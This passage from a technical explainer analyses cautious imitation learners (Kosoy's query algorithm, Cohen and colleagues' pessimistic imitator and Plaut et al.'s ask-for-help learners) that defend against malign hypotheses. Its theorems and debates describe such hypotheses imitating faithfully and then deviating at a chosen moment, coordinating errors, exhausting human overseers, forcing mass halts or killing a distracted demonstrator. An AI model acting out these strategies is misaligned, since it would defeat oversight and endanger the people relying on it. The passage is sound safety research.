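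- if p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, it outputs 0;
- if p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, it outputs 1;
- otherwise it asks the user, and deletes the hypotheses that predicted wrongly.

Let ε be 0.1. If p₀ is 0.6 and p₁ is 0.3, the learner outputs 0. Even if the malign hypotheses all predict 0, removing them leaves at least 0.5 against 0.3, so they didn't decide the vote. If p₀ is 0.35 and p₁ is 0.3, they might have decided it, so the learner asks for help. Once the total remaining weight is 0.1 or less, neither side can lead by more than 0.1, so the learner follows the unanimity rule and answers only when all its hypotheses agree.

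To count the queries, let W = p₀ + p₁ be the total remaining weight before a query. The learner asks only if the two sides differ by at most ε, so the larger side has at most (W + ε)/2. Only one side survives the answer. The new total W′ therefore satisfies

W′ ≤ (W + ε)/2, which is the same as W′ − ε ≤ (W − ε)/2.

Each query at least halves the amount by which the total weight exceeds ε. W is at most 1 at the start, so after about log₂(1/ε) queries it is no more than about 2ε. Every remaining hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, so at most about 2ε/δ of them are left. From then on each query deletes at least one, because the learner asks only when both sides have some support. Leaving out constant factors, the number of queries is

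O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ).

Suppose ε = 2^(−10) and δ = 2^(−20). The malign hypotheses then have at most about a thousandth of the prior weight, but this may be 1,024 times the weight of the true hypothesis. Kosoy's formula gives 10 + 1,024 = 1,034 queries if the constant factors are 1. An exact limit comes from applying the inequality 20 times, which leaves a total weight below 2^(−10) + 2^(−20), or 1,025δ. At most 1,024 hypotheses then remain, so the learner makes at most 1,023 further queries, for a total of 1,043. Under the unanimity rule, up to 2^20 hypotheses may have a weight of at least δ, so the learner could make 1,048,575 queries in the worst case.

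The algorithm's query limit is about as high as before in Christiano's hard case, where N − 1 of the N equally weighted hypotheses may be malign, so ε/δ is N − 1. But if only 1,000 of a million equally weighted hypotheses are malign, ε/δ is 1,000, and the other 999,000 add only about ten queries. The number of queries now depends mainly on the malign-to-true ratio, which is at most ε/δ, rather than on the total number of hypotheses. Christiano agreed that this settles the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans, but he considered it open whether ε/δ is small enough in reality.

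The sketch also assumes that there are only two actions, every hypothesis is deterministic, and the predictor outputs the most likely action. Kosoy was fairly sure that removing these restrictions is mostly a technical matter, but Cohen was less sure about demonstrators who act partly at random.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Kosoy lists four assumptions behind the algorithm's safety:

1. The prior weight of the true hypothesis is at least δ, and the designers know δ.
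2. The total prior weight of the malign hypotheses is at most ε, and the designers know ε.
3. Any predictor that uses a part of the prior without malign hypotheses is safe.
4. If some behavior is safe, it stays safe when the learner asks the user instead of making a prediction.

Kosoy admits that δ and ε are not easy to determine, though she expects any alignment method to need similar parameters. Setting δ too high makes the learner discard the true hypothesis at the start, and setting ε too low lets malign hypotheses decide a vote without triggering a query.

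When the first two assumptions hold, the learner's output at every step is either the user's answer or what the predictor would have output with all malign hypotheses removed. The last two assumptions then make the learner's behavior as a whole safe. This guarantee is weaker than the unanimity rule's, because the true hypothesis may be outvoted. The learner can then output a false prediction without asking, and since it gets no feedback, it can repeat the error indefinitely. The third assumption is that such errors, which are not caused by malign hypotheses, do no serious harm.

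An earlier version of this assumption said that following any non-malign hypothesis at any given time is safe. Kosoy herself called that version "cheating", because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

For example, suppose a learner has to predict which of three chemicals a technician's written plan puts in a tank, and the mixture explodes only if all three go in. Three equally weighted hypotheses each predict a different pair. None is malign, and one is true. For each chemical, two hypotheses predict that the plan includes it and one predicts that it doesn't. With a small ε, this two-to-one lead is enough for the learner to add all three chemicals without asking, and the tank explodes. Under the unanimity rule, the learner would have asked about the first chemical, and its finished mixture would have matched the plan.

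The final version of the assumption covers this case only by definition, since it requires the predictor's behavior as a whole to be safe. Kosoy found the assumption plausible but wanted a formal justification. She had earlier suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy is complex relative to the demonstrator, meaning that a program given a full description of the demonstrator would still need many extra bits to produce the strategy. That alternative doesn't seem to help with the tank, because "add everything" takes very few bits.

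Kosoy also warned that even when every prediction is correct, an attacker might be able to exploit the physical difference between a user taking an action and an AI taking the same action.

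## How does the pessimistic imitation learner work, and what is proved about it?

Kosoy's algorithm requires a demonstrator who always makes the same choice in the same situation. The learner in Cohen and colleagues' *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* can also imitate a person who acts partly at random, in any kind of environment. It is pessimistic in that it takes each action with the lowest probability that any credible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, it asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

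### Random choices in a world that never restarts

Suppose a clerk decides certain refund requests by feel and approves 70% of them. One model of the clerk gives approval a probability of 0.7, and another gives it 0.6. Both models allow approvals and refusals, so a learner that deletes only contradicted models keeps both forever. If it deleted every model whose favored prediction failed, the clerk's first refusal would eliminate the true model. The learner therefore has to adjust the models' weights gradually as evidence accumulates. Randomness also lets the agents in a malign model attack more subtly, by shifting a few percent of probability toward an action without any single answer exposing them.

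A separate difficulty is that the learner's actions affect the world. Earlier theorists assumed that the learner practices in repeated episodes, like a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash. Even then, errors compound, because one wrong action can lead to situations that the demonstrator never faced. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell studied an imitator whose predictions have an error rate of ε in the demonstrator's own situations, and they could only bound its error over an episode of T steps by T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that bound is 10, whereas errors that didn't compound would add up to 0.1.

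Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation could cover everything clients might need. The learner can't finish training before it starts to act, because its own actions change what it will face. It therefore keeps training for as long as it operates, and the aim is for it to make fewer queries over time.

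### From credible models to an action

At each step, with history h, the learner does the following:

1. It gives each model π the posterior weight w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × Π π(a_k | h_k), where the product covers only the queried steps k. Here a_k is the action the demonstrator chose at step k, and h_k is the history before it.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and forms the top set. The model in nth place belongs to this set if w_n ≥ α (w_1 + … + w_n), where α is a small number that the designers choose.
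3. For each action a, it finds p(a), the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to a. It takes action a itself with probability p(a).
4. With the remaining probability, θ = 1 − Σ p(a), it makes a query, and the demonstrator chooses the action.

The top set never contains more than 1/α models. A model's weight determines whether it is in the set, but all members have equal power to lower an action's probability. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), Ebtekar and Cohen describe the learner as refusing to act under Knightian uncertainty about the human, by which they mean ignorance about situations for which an agent has no learned model. The idea of taking the minimum over credible models comes from an earlier reward-seeking agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). If every model is deterministic, the rule becomes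 the unanimity rule applied to the top set.

The table shows one step for the clerk's imitator, with α = 0.01. All three models are in the top set. The malign one has most of the weight, and its agents want the imitator to send the company's money abroad.

| Model | Posterior weight | Approve | Refuse | Send the money abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malign | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| True | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
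| Mistaken | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

A learner that used a weighted vote would send the money with probability 0.08. The pessimistic learner approves with probability 0.60, refuses with probability 0.30 and asks the clerk with probability 0.10. It never sends the money, because the true model gives that action probability 0.

The attack still has a small effect. When the learner asks, the clerk approves 70% of the time, so the total probability of approval is 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.67, and that of refusal is 0.33. The malign model has moved three percentage points from approval to refusal. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen says that shifting probability between actions the demonstrator might really take is one of the few things left for agents to do when their main plan can't succeed.

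The malign model loses weight slowly if its agents are this subtle. Each approval at such a query multiplies the ratio of its weight to the true model's by 0.60/0.70, and a refusal leaves the ratio unchanged. The clerk has to approve 41 requests at these queries before the malign model's weight falls below a hundredth of the true model's. If the malign model gave the transfer probability 1, all three minimums would be 0, so the learner would certainly ask the clerk, whose answer would reduce the malign model's weight to zero.

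The protection disappears if α is too large. The true model has 0.15/0.95, or about 16%, of the combined weight of the first two models. With α = 0.2, only the malign model would remain in the top set, and the learner would follow it completely.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses a closely related rule for k generative models, of which at least s are safe. It draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After a fixed number of rejected candidates, it abstains. With s = 1 and one attempt, the chance of any output is the lowest probability that any model assigns it. This matches the imitator, except that the method abstains where the imitator would query. But the method doesn't learn which models to trust.

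### The five theorems

Let w be the prior weight of the true model, |A| the number of actions, and θ_t the query probability at step t. Let E be the event that the true model stays in the top set at every step. One quantity appears in most of the bounds:

s = |A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12).

**Theorem 1, limited querying.**

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ s, summed over all steps t.

The query probability must therefore tend to 0, though the number of queries may be infinite. If θ_t were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the learner would still make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps and would never stop querying.

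**Theorem 2, the truth stays in the top set.**

P(E) ≥ 1 − α/w.

If α is a thousandth of w, the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 99.9%. The proof uses the inverse of the true model's posterior weight, which cannot rise on average. Suppose the true model has weight 0.2, so the inverse is 5, and it gives approval a probability of 0.7, while a rival with weight 0.8 gives it 0.6. An approval raises the true model's weight to about 0.226, for an inverse of 4.43, and a refusal lowers it to about 0.158, for an inverse of 6.33. Because the clerk actually approves with probability 0.7, the average inverse is 0.7 × 4.43 + 0.3 × 6.33 = 5, the same as before. By a standard result about quantities that cannot rise on average, the probability that the inverse ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w.

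In the forum discussion, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger worried that malign models might cooperate by all copying the true model until it dropped out of the top set, and then erring together. Theorem 2 limits the chance of this, because models that give the same probabilities as the true one gain no weight relative to it, and models that give different ones lose weight on average. Cohen replied that the true model will not drop out if α is low enough, but will soon drop out if α is too high.

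**Theorem 3, convergence.** Let d_t(a) be the demonstrator's real probability of action a, and p_t(a) the learner's minimum. If α < w, then

E[Σ (Σ |p_t(a) − d_t(a)|)³ | E] ≤ s / (1 − α/w),

where the inner sum covers the actions and the outer one the steps. This follows directly from Theorem 1. While the true model is in the top set, no minimum can exceed the real probability, and the shortfalls add up to exactly θ_t.

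Together, these results show that an imitator can learn to act without help and still come to resemble its demonstrator. Each result alone would mean little, because a learner could satisfy Theorem 1 by never asking for help and could match the demonstrator perfectly by always asking. The two remaining theorems concern events in the world. They also require "fairness", which means that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whether the machine or the person chose it.

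**Theorem 4, the KL bound.** For the first t steps, and given E,

KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator) ≤ s^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions over everything that happens, one with the imitator in charge and one with the demonstrator acting throughout. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's two probabilities, weighting outcomes by their probability under the imitator's distribution. The bound on the total divergence grows, but more slowly than t, so the divergence per step tends to 0.

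The divergence in Theorem 4 depends on the order of the two distributions. If the demonstrator never takes an action that the imitator takes 1% of the time, this divergence is infinite, while the reverse divergence is only about 0.01. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* points out that ordinary Bayesian imitation reliably keeps only the reverse divergence small. The pessimistic learner should rarely do things its demonstrator would never do, though it may fail to do some things the demonstrator would.

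**Theorem 5, unlikely events stay unlikely.** Let B be any event in the first t steps, b its probability if the demonstrator acted throughout, and X = t² s / b. Under the imitator,

P(B and E) ≤ t² s / (ln(X/27) − 3 ln ln(1 + X^(1/3)/3))³.

The bound approaches 0 as b does, but only as a power of a logarithm. The designers don't have to list the bad events in advance or assume a limit on how bad they can be, as earlier theory did. Under that assumption, raising the chance of a disaster from one in a billion to 1% does about as much damage as raising it from 1% to 2%. Cohen and colleagues think the first change is much more alarming, since people may have had very good reasons to keep the chance so low.

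Theorem 5 depends on a simple inequality. While the true model is in the top set, the learner takes action a itself with probability at most d(a). With probability θ it asks the demonstrator, who then chooses a with probability d(a). The total probability of a is therefore at most (1 + θ) d(a). Over many steps the factors of 1 + θ multiply, and the proof can bound their product only loosely, because Theorem 1 limits queries only on average, and the learner might ask for unusually long in a very unlikely event. The inequality is also loose when θ = 1, because the demonstrator then always makes the choice, so the real factor is 1, while the inequality allows 2.

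The same inequality gives a much more useful guarantee for disasters that a single action can cause. Suppose the demonstrator would take such an action with probability at most ε in any situation. The imitator's probability is then at most 2ε per step while the true model is in the top set, so the chance of disaster in t steps is at most 2εt + α/w. If ε is 10^(−12), α/w is 10^(−6) and t is a million, this bound is three in a million. It does not depend on s. Theorem 5 covers the harder case, in which harm builds up over many steps that each look ordinary.

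### Why the credible models come to agree

The proof of Theorem 1 begins with a learner that only predicts a sequence and sees every item in it. Let μ_t(x) be the true probability that the next item is x, and m_t(x) the lowest probability in the top set. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[Σ (μ_t(x) − m_t(x))²] ≤ α^(−3) (24/w + 12), summed over all steps t and items x.

The proof starts with the weighted average of the n leading models' forecasts. Together, these n models always have at least as much weight as the true model, because the true model is either one of them or outweighed by each of them. The proof uses this to show that the expected sum of the average's squared errors is at most 6/w + 3, however long the sequence is.

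The proof then recovers a single model's forecast from two such averages. Suppose the two leading models together give an item a probability of 0.52, the three leading models together give it 0.50, and the third has a tenth of the three models' combined weight. Then 0.50 = 0.9 × 0.52 + 0.1 × q, so the third model's forecast q is 0.32. If both averages approach the truth, the third model's forecast does too, although its error can be about ten times larger. Each model in the top set has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the models above it, which limits the magnification to about 1/α, or 1/α² for squared errors. There are at most 1/α such models, which gives the factor α^(−3).

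Unlike this predictor, an imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it queries the demonstrator. At each step the squared disagreement is θ², but the learner observes the choice only with probability θ, so the step contributes θ³ in expectation. The prediction result therefore bounds a sum of cubes instead of a sum of squares, with an extra factor of |A|.

The learner's probability of asking for data equals the disagreement among its credible models, so it gets data when it needs them. Malign models that agree with the true one for a million steps cause no queries until they diverge, and then the learner asks. A critic feared that rare queries would let malign models through. Cohen replied that the queries become infrequent but remain well timed.

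### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the learner with a small simulation. A travel agency employee chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request, she sends a restaurant team yes-or-no answers to four questions, about vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and whether the place is photogenic. Her probability of answering yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client and question. A model of her is a list of these 12 probabilities, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 models. A client leaves if a wrong set of four probabilities explains the recommendations to date more than 100 times as well as the right set.

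The simulation used α = 10^(−14) and ran for 2^15 = 32,768 steps, with a request arriving in about 12,300 of them. Across 20 runs, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, or about 4% of the number of requests, and no client ever left.

The learner makes this many queries because each answer changes the odds between a probability of 1/3 and one of 2/3 by only a factor of two. A rival that differs from the true model in one of these values stays in the top set until its weight falls below 10^(−14), which is about 2^(−46.5), so answers that favor the true model must outnumber those that favor the rival by 47. If the real probability is 2/3, this takes about 141 queries on average, or 423 for three clients.

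An example from step 1,000 shows how cautious the learner is. For a photogenic restaurant with a Michelin star but no vegetarian options or local specialties, the leading model of the second client gave a probability of 0.22. Another model, with about a four-millionth of the leading model's weight, gave 0.11, and the imitator used 0.11.

The simulation shows that the learner can be cautious without constantly asking for help, but it doesn't test the defense against malign hypotheses. Every model in it is a fixed list of probabilities, so none can predict well for a while and then switch to bad predictions, as a malign hypothesis could.

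The theorem's bound is far from the observed number of queries. There are 17 actions, because the employee can give 16 combinations of answers or do nothing. If all models have equal prior weight, w is 1/531,441, and

s = 17 × 10^42 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^50.

The cube of a probability is never larger than the probability, so the expected sum of cubes is at most the expected number of queries, which was about 487. A learner that queried at all 32,768 steps would also satisfy the bound, so Theorem 1 is uninformative at this scale. With a larger α, such as w/100, the bound would still be about 3 × 10^31. Even with only two equally weighted models, two actions and α = 0.01, it would be 120 million.

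Theorem 5 has the same problem. It guarantees at most a 1% chance that the imitator loses a client while the true model stays in the top set only if the employee's own chance of losing one is below about e^(−3 × 10^20). Theorem 2 gives a much better bound, limiting the chance that the true model ever leaves the top set to about five in a billion.

The large constants may come from the method of proof. Cohen and colleagues call their route to the bound "fairly circuitous" and don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved. When Christiano asked how many queries it would take to keep the probability of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's, Cohen had no bound of that form. He was about 75% confident that the limitation lay in the proof technique, not the algorithm. Larger experiments could help settle this, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* calls the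 imitator intractable and concludes that researchers lack the tools to test it empirically. The imitator is computable if the class contains only programs that run in linear time, but it could still require too much computation to run in practice.

### The fourth power of 1/w

The bound also becomes much worse as the true model's prior probability w falls. It contains factors of about 1/w and α^(−3), and α has to be smaller than w, so the bound grows at least as fast as w^(−4). Under a prior based on program length, each extra bit in the true model's description multiplies the bound by 16.

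Christiano's hard case accounts for one factor of 1/w, because eliminating each bad model in that case can take a separate query. The other three powers come from the proof, and Cohen and colleagues say they may have missed a better result.

They suggest reducing the problem by having the demonstrator choose every action for the first N steps. The posterior weight at the end of this period serves as the prior weight in the theorems. If models with half the total weight confidently predict the wrong action at each step, the true model's weight nearly doubles each time, and 30 steps raise it about a billionfold. In the worst case, only one model errs at each step, so with a million equally weighted models, the first step would raise the true model's weight only from 1/1,000,000 to 1/999,999.

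This pre-training removes ordinary mistaken models quickly, but malign models can agree with the true one throughout it. Cohen estimated in the forum discussion that when only these malign models and the true one remain, the true model's weight w is about the inverse of the malign-to-true ratio, so a ratio of 1,000 gives a w of about 0.001. With α = 10^(−5) and two actions, s is still about 5 × 10^19, though this is far better than starting with a description hundreds of bits long.

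### What the guarantees take for granted

All five theorems assume realizability. Cohen and colleagues hope an approximation would be enough. They find it plausible that if the best available model of the demonstrator rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them too, but they don't prove this. Without the true model, the minimum protects only against errors that the top models don't share. If every model in the table gave the transfer abroad a probability of 0.1, the learner would make the transfer one time in ten without asking.

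Some assumption of this general kind seems unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can ask a mentor and must avoid irreparable mistakes. They object to the Bayesian approach because it requires a prior that contains the truth and a posterior that can be computed. They instead assume that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with a loss of safety at most proportional to the distance between the situations.

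Even with this assumption, they prove that in the worst case a learner either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the standard theory, the total risk added by the learner and its rate of asking both tend to 0 as the time horizon grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward. These learners don't compute posterior weights over programs, but they need to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's.

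The designers of the pessimistic imitator must also guess w to choose α. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they have no general method for estimating w. In the forum discussion, Koen Holtman described what could happen if the guess is wrong. His example has 10^10 equally weighted models, each an excellent planner with its own goal. The demonstrator has a hammer and will smash the machine if it misbehaves. The false models therefore all predict the expected actions until the demonstrator is distracted, and then all predict an action that kills the demonstrator.

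If α is 10^(−4), the top set contains only 10,000 of these models, and the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. When it is missing, the learner kills the demonstrator without asking. Later queries get no answer, so the learner gradually discards every model that predicts one. It ends up accurately imitating a demonstrator who does nothing. If α is below 10^(−10), the top set contains all the models. The true model's prediction then differs from the others' at the critical moment, so the learner asks. Theorem 2 covers only this second case, because 1 − α/w is negative in the first.

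Setting α very low is the obvious precaution, and the number of queries it adds depends on the class of models. In the travel agency example, dividing α by 1,000 would raise the required lead from 47 answers to 57, which adds only about 90 queries. In a class with many malign models that err at different times, a lower α could admit a thousand times as many of them to the top set, and each could cause a separate query.

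Theorems 4 and 5 also assume fairness, which means that the world's next observation and the demonstrator's next choice may depend on past actions and observations, but not on who chose each action. Without this condition, copying a person's actions might not produce the same consequences. For example, a client who learns that a machine wrote the last ten emails may react differently to the eleventh. The condition would also fail if a demonstrator who answers only 4% of requests got out of practice and started choosing differently.

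Kosoy's warning about the physical difference between a user's action and an AI's concerns fairness. She adds that agents in a malign hypothesis might attack through the physical side effects of the computation rather than through the imitator's output. A rule for choosing outputs can't prevent this. The best defense she knows is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Cohen agreed that his method doesn't prevent this attack.

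Cohen and Hutter give a reason to think such attacks unlikely. Engineers build computers to follow their programs reliably, so a reasoning process inside a predictor has never observed its computation directly affecting the outside world. To consider that possibility, it would need a more complicated model of its own actions, and it has no evidence for one. Their argument concerns a process that aims only to predict accurately. It is less reassuring about the agents in a malign hypothesis, who may study the outside world for its own sake and work out that somebody is running them.

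Finally, the imitator is only about as safe as the person it copies. Cohen and Hutter argue that this is safe enough to avoid human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an imitator that caused it would be imitating a human very poorly. This argument implies that b in Theorem 5 is small, but nobody can show that it is as small as the theorem requires at any realistic scale.

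It also assumes that the person remains the one giving the answers. Kosoy notes that if the imitator predicts a person far into the future, or in hypothetical situations, it may predict scenarios where a hostile AI has taken control. The true model would then give that AI's actions some probability, and taking the minimum over the top set wouldn't reduce that probability to zero.

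## How often would these learners have to ask, and is asking safe?

Most false hypotheses take a cautious learner few queries to rule out, because they err early and one answer can remove many of them. The ones that take many queries are malign hypotheses that agree with the true one until a moment their agents have chosen. Kosoy's algorithm may need a number of queries roughly proportional to the malign-to-true ratio if the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same situation. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, Christiano expects the number to grow with the square of the ratio, as he writes in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The proven bound for the pessimistic imitator grows with the fourth power of the ratio. For a ratio of 1,000, ignoring constants, these figures are a thousand, a million and a trillion.

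The ratio is about 1,000 if malign models are ten bits shorter than the true one, and 2^100, or about 10^30, if they are 100 bits shorter. Even if the number of queries were only proportional to the ratio, a person answering a billion questions a second would need 40 trillion years in the 100-bit case. The learner must also run the hypotheses it compares, so the amount of computation it needs rises with the ratio too. Christiano gives significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more, and he believes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, agrees.

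### How large the ratio might be

Christiano would be surprised if the lengths of the shortest honest and malign models differed by less than 100 bits, given that each would be about a trillion bits long. He makes an exception for models whose skills are almost entirely separate from their values, since replacing one set of values with another might then change the length by very few bits.

Cohen's best guess is that the honest model is shorter than the malign one. A malign model must predict correctly until the attack, so it has to compute what the demonstrator would really do. It also has to compute when and how to deviate. The part that computes the demonstrator's real behavior could serve as a model by itself, and Cohen thinks it must be simpler than the whole.

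Christiano answers that a part of a program need not be simpler than the whole, because a short program can compute a longer one and then run it. Suppose a direct description of the demonstrator takes 1,000 bits, while a malign 700-bit program simulates a universe whose inhabitants work out that description. The description is then part of what the malign program computes, even though it is 300 bits longer than the program.

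Designers might try to write an honest model that reasons its way to the description as the inhabitants do. Christiano says this step is the hard part. If it always worked, the simplest model would be honest and nobody would need a further defense. Cohen's main view is that the simplest model would be honest, and he works on malign models in case he is wrong. Christiano thinks this view clearly fails in the limit, because agents with goals would take over universes with simple physics, and probably fails for smaller models too. Cohen replied that such agents might still involve a meaningful overhead. They did not resolve the disagreement, and nobody has measured the overhead.

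Cohen also tried to show that Christiano's position leads to a regress. Suppose a malign model M₁ usually overtakes the true model. If M₁ had itself generated the data, M₁ would be the true model, so by the same reasoning another malign model, M₂, should overtake it, and so on. Christiano answered that M₁ overtakes the true model by replacing a bad simplicity prior with a better one, which lets it converge on the truth faster. There is no reason to expect the same gain a second time. On this account, the ratio measures how much worse the designers' prior is than the one that M₁'s agents would use.

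A high ratio of malign weight to the true model's weight doesn't always mean many queries. Cohen pointed out that it takes only one query to stop a single malign model, even if it has a million times the true model's weight. Christiano replied that if a malign model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there could be about 2^100 malign models shorter than the true one, because adding arbitrary bits creates variants. But the variants need separate queries only if they err at different steps. If the added bits do nothing, all the variants err at the same step and one query removes them all.

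### Whether malign models would err together

Removing 2^100 equally weighted malign models takes 2^100 queries if each errs at a different step, but only about 660 if a tenth of the remaining models err at each query.

Cohen expects something closer to the second case. Some decisions matter much more than others, and agents in many models will want to influence those. Spreading the errors out would wear down the demonstrator, which would help malign models as a group. But wearing down the demonstrator is a public good, because a model that gives up a valuable moment for an obscure one takes the whole loss while other malign models get the benefit.

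Christiano objected that competent agents wouldn't all choose moments when the learner is almost certain to ask. If the chance of discovery is 99.99% at an important moment and small at a less important one, the less important one is the better choice. Cohen compared the agents to firms that compete until nobody makes a profit. Christiano replied that those firms have nowhere else to sell, whereas the agents are like firms in a world with more countries than firms. A firm that finds one market crowded can move to another.

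He then gave a rough argument about the damage. Suppose the users will answer a billion queries, and there are two billion competent malign models. At some of the two billion best opportunities for an attack, the learner must ask with probability at most one half. Competent models would do at least as well as they would by attacking there. The users should therefore expect at least half the damage that an attack at the least valuable of those opportunities would do.

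Cohen answered that this gets the order of moves wrong. The learner asks when a credible model disagrees, rather than deciding in advance which moments to guard, so an attack triggers the query that defeats it. If α is low enough to keep the true model in the top set, the agents can do little but wait. They might hope that other models will attack first and that the users, tired of answering, will raise α. But each would rather leave the attacks that fail to others. Cohen also cares about the long-run share of steps that need a query, not the total number of queries, so he counts a long enough delay as a success.

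Cohen is right about the learner as he and his colleagues define it, because it has no limit on queries. But its users may lose patience and stop answering after a billion queries, or raise α to get fewer. Either choice creates the fixed budget that Christiano's argument assumes.

Uncoordinated models also won't necessarily err at the same moments. If 1,000 models each pick one of 1,000 moments at random, they pick about 632 different ones, which saves the learner little more than a third of the queries. Cohen needs the models to concentrate heavily on a few moments.

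### Whether they could coordinate

Evan Hubinger asked why capable agents wouldn't solve this coordination problem. Cohen replied that the models act only once and have no causal contact. If two of them cooperate by spreading out their errors, a third that takes the best moment for itself benefits from their restraint as much as they do. Some decision theories let agents cooperate without contact if each one's choice depends on what the other would choose. But free-riding models exist, since anyone can write one down, and Cohen thinks cooperating unconditionally is a bad choice under any decision theory.

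Hubinger pointed out that one can also write down models that cooperate unconditionally, and he expected them to outcompete the free-riders. Cohen answered that writing cooperation into a model adds length, which models avoid when their agents arise naturally from simple physics. He also thought free-riders would get the larger share, just as people who don't wait for the fruit on public trees to ripen eat it before those who do. Hubinger's point still partly holds for survival, because a free-rider that attacks while the true model is in the top set loses its weight, and the patient models remain.

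Another commenter suggested that the agents might not need to bargain, because their goals could partly overlap. An agent might prefer that another malign model take control if its own attempt had a 0.1% chance of success and a 99.9% chance of ending the experiment. Cohen thought this possible but uncommon. He argued that most such agents would probably find very little of value in our world, whether humans or a random rival ran it.

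This reply works only if different models contain different agents. In Xu's account of the attack, a single simple universe may dominate the prior, and its inhabitants can broadcast through many channels at once, each belonging to a different program. One civilization could therefore schedule an error on one channel for Monday and on another for Tuesday, without facing a free-rider problem.

### What can go wrong when a learner asks

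Kosoy's safety argument assumes that safe behavior stays safe if the learner asks the user instead of predicting. She says people should question this assumption, and there are several reasons to.

Asking takes time, and waiting can be dangerous, as when a driving system finds that its hypotheses disagree two seconds before a collision. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes a way to avoid this delay. The system always acts on its prediction of what a person would say, and it consults the person about a randomly chosen share of its decisions, say 0.001%. The real answer can arrive long afterward, so one person could oversee thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day.

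This requires few questions, but it gives up the protection against a single well-timed error. If a malign hypothesis errs once, the chance that a person reviews the decision is one in 100,000. Even then, the system still acts on its prediction, so the person's answer may come too late.

Christiano also asks whether all cautious systems might halt at the same moment. Systems with the same prior and similar data would give weight to the same malign hypotheses, which could cause disagreements in all of them at once. If the systems run power grids, halting them all could itself be a disaster. That could even be the purpose of the attack, since a hypothesis with too little weight to determine an action may still have enough to force a query. Kosoy proposes starting with a single AI project that researches how to organize the world, rather than relying on huge numbers of supervised machines. Halting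 that project would be less dangerous, but her plan changes how AI is used and doesn't make the query itself safer.

The user may also answer wrongly. If a clerk presses the wrong key, a learner that deletes every contradicted hypothesis will delete the one that describes what the clerk meant to do. A hypothesis that also predicts the clerk's mistakes can survive, but a learner that follows it will imitate those mistakes. People who rarely answer may make more mistakes. Christiano notes that someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten the job, though he thinks occasional practice would prevent this.

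Finally, the same action can have different effects depending on who takes it. Cohen and colleagues let the learner consider only models in which the demonstrator makes every choice, so no model can predict one action for the person and another for the machine. But a clerk who enters a strange payment may remember it and mention it to a colleague, whereas if a machine enters it, nobody has that memory, and a fraudster could exploit this. All the models make the same prediction about what the clerk would type, so the learner has no reason to ask.

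### Avoiding catastrophe with few queries

Plaut and colleagues study how much help a learner needs to avoid irreparable mistakes, whatever causes them. In each of T rounds, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe when the input is x, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of the payoffs. The learner never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

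The guarantee compares the learner's chance of survival with the mentor's, so it offers little assurance if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid any use of AI for which no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

They call their assumption about similar situations "local generalization":

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Here m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and L is a constant.

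The proof that this isn't enough by itself divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. Each section has its own safe action, and a query in one section reveals nothing about the others. A wrong action is perfectly safe at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle.

Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, with L = 1. The learner can only guess in the sections that never get a query, and there are at least 9,000 of them. It guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, although the mentor is never in danger. An opponent can choose the number of sections to produce this result as T grows, however slowly the number of queries falls behind the number of rounds.

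The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. A finite Littlestone dimension suffices. This is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when the learner sees the right answer after every prediction. A finite VC dimension also suffices if the opponent can choose only a spread-out distribution of inputs, not each exact input. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class allows every combination of answers.

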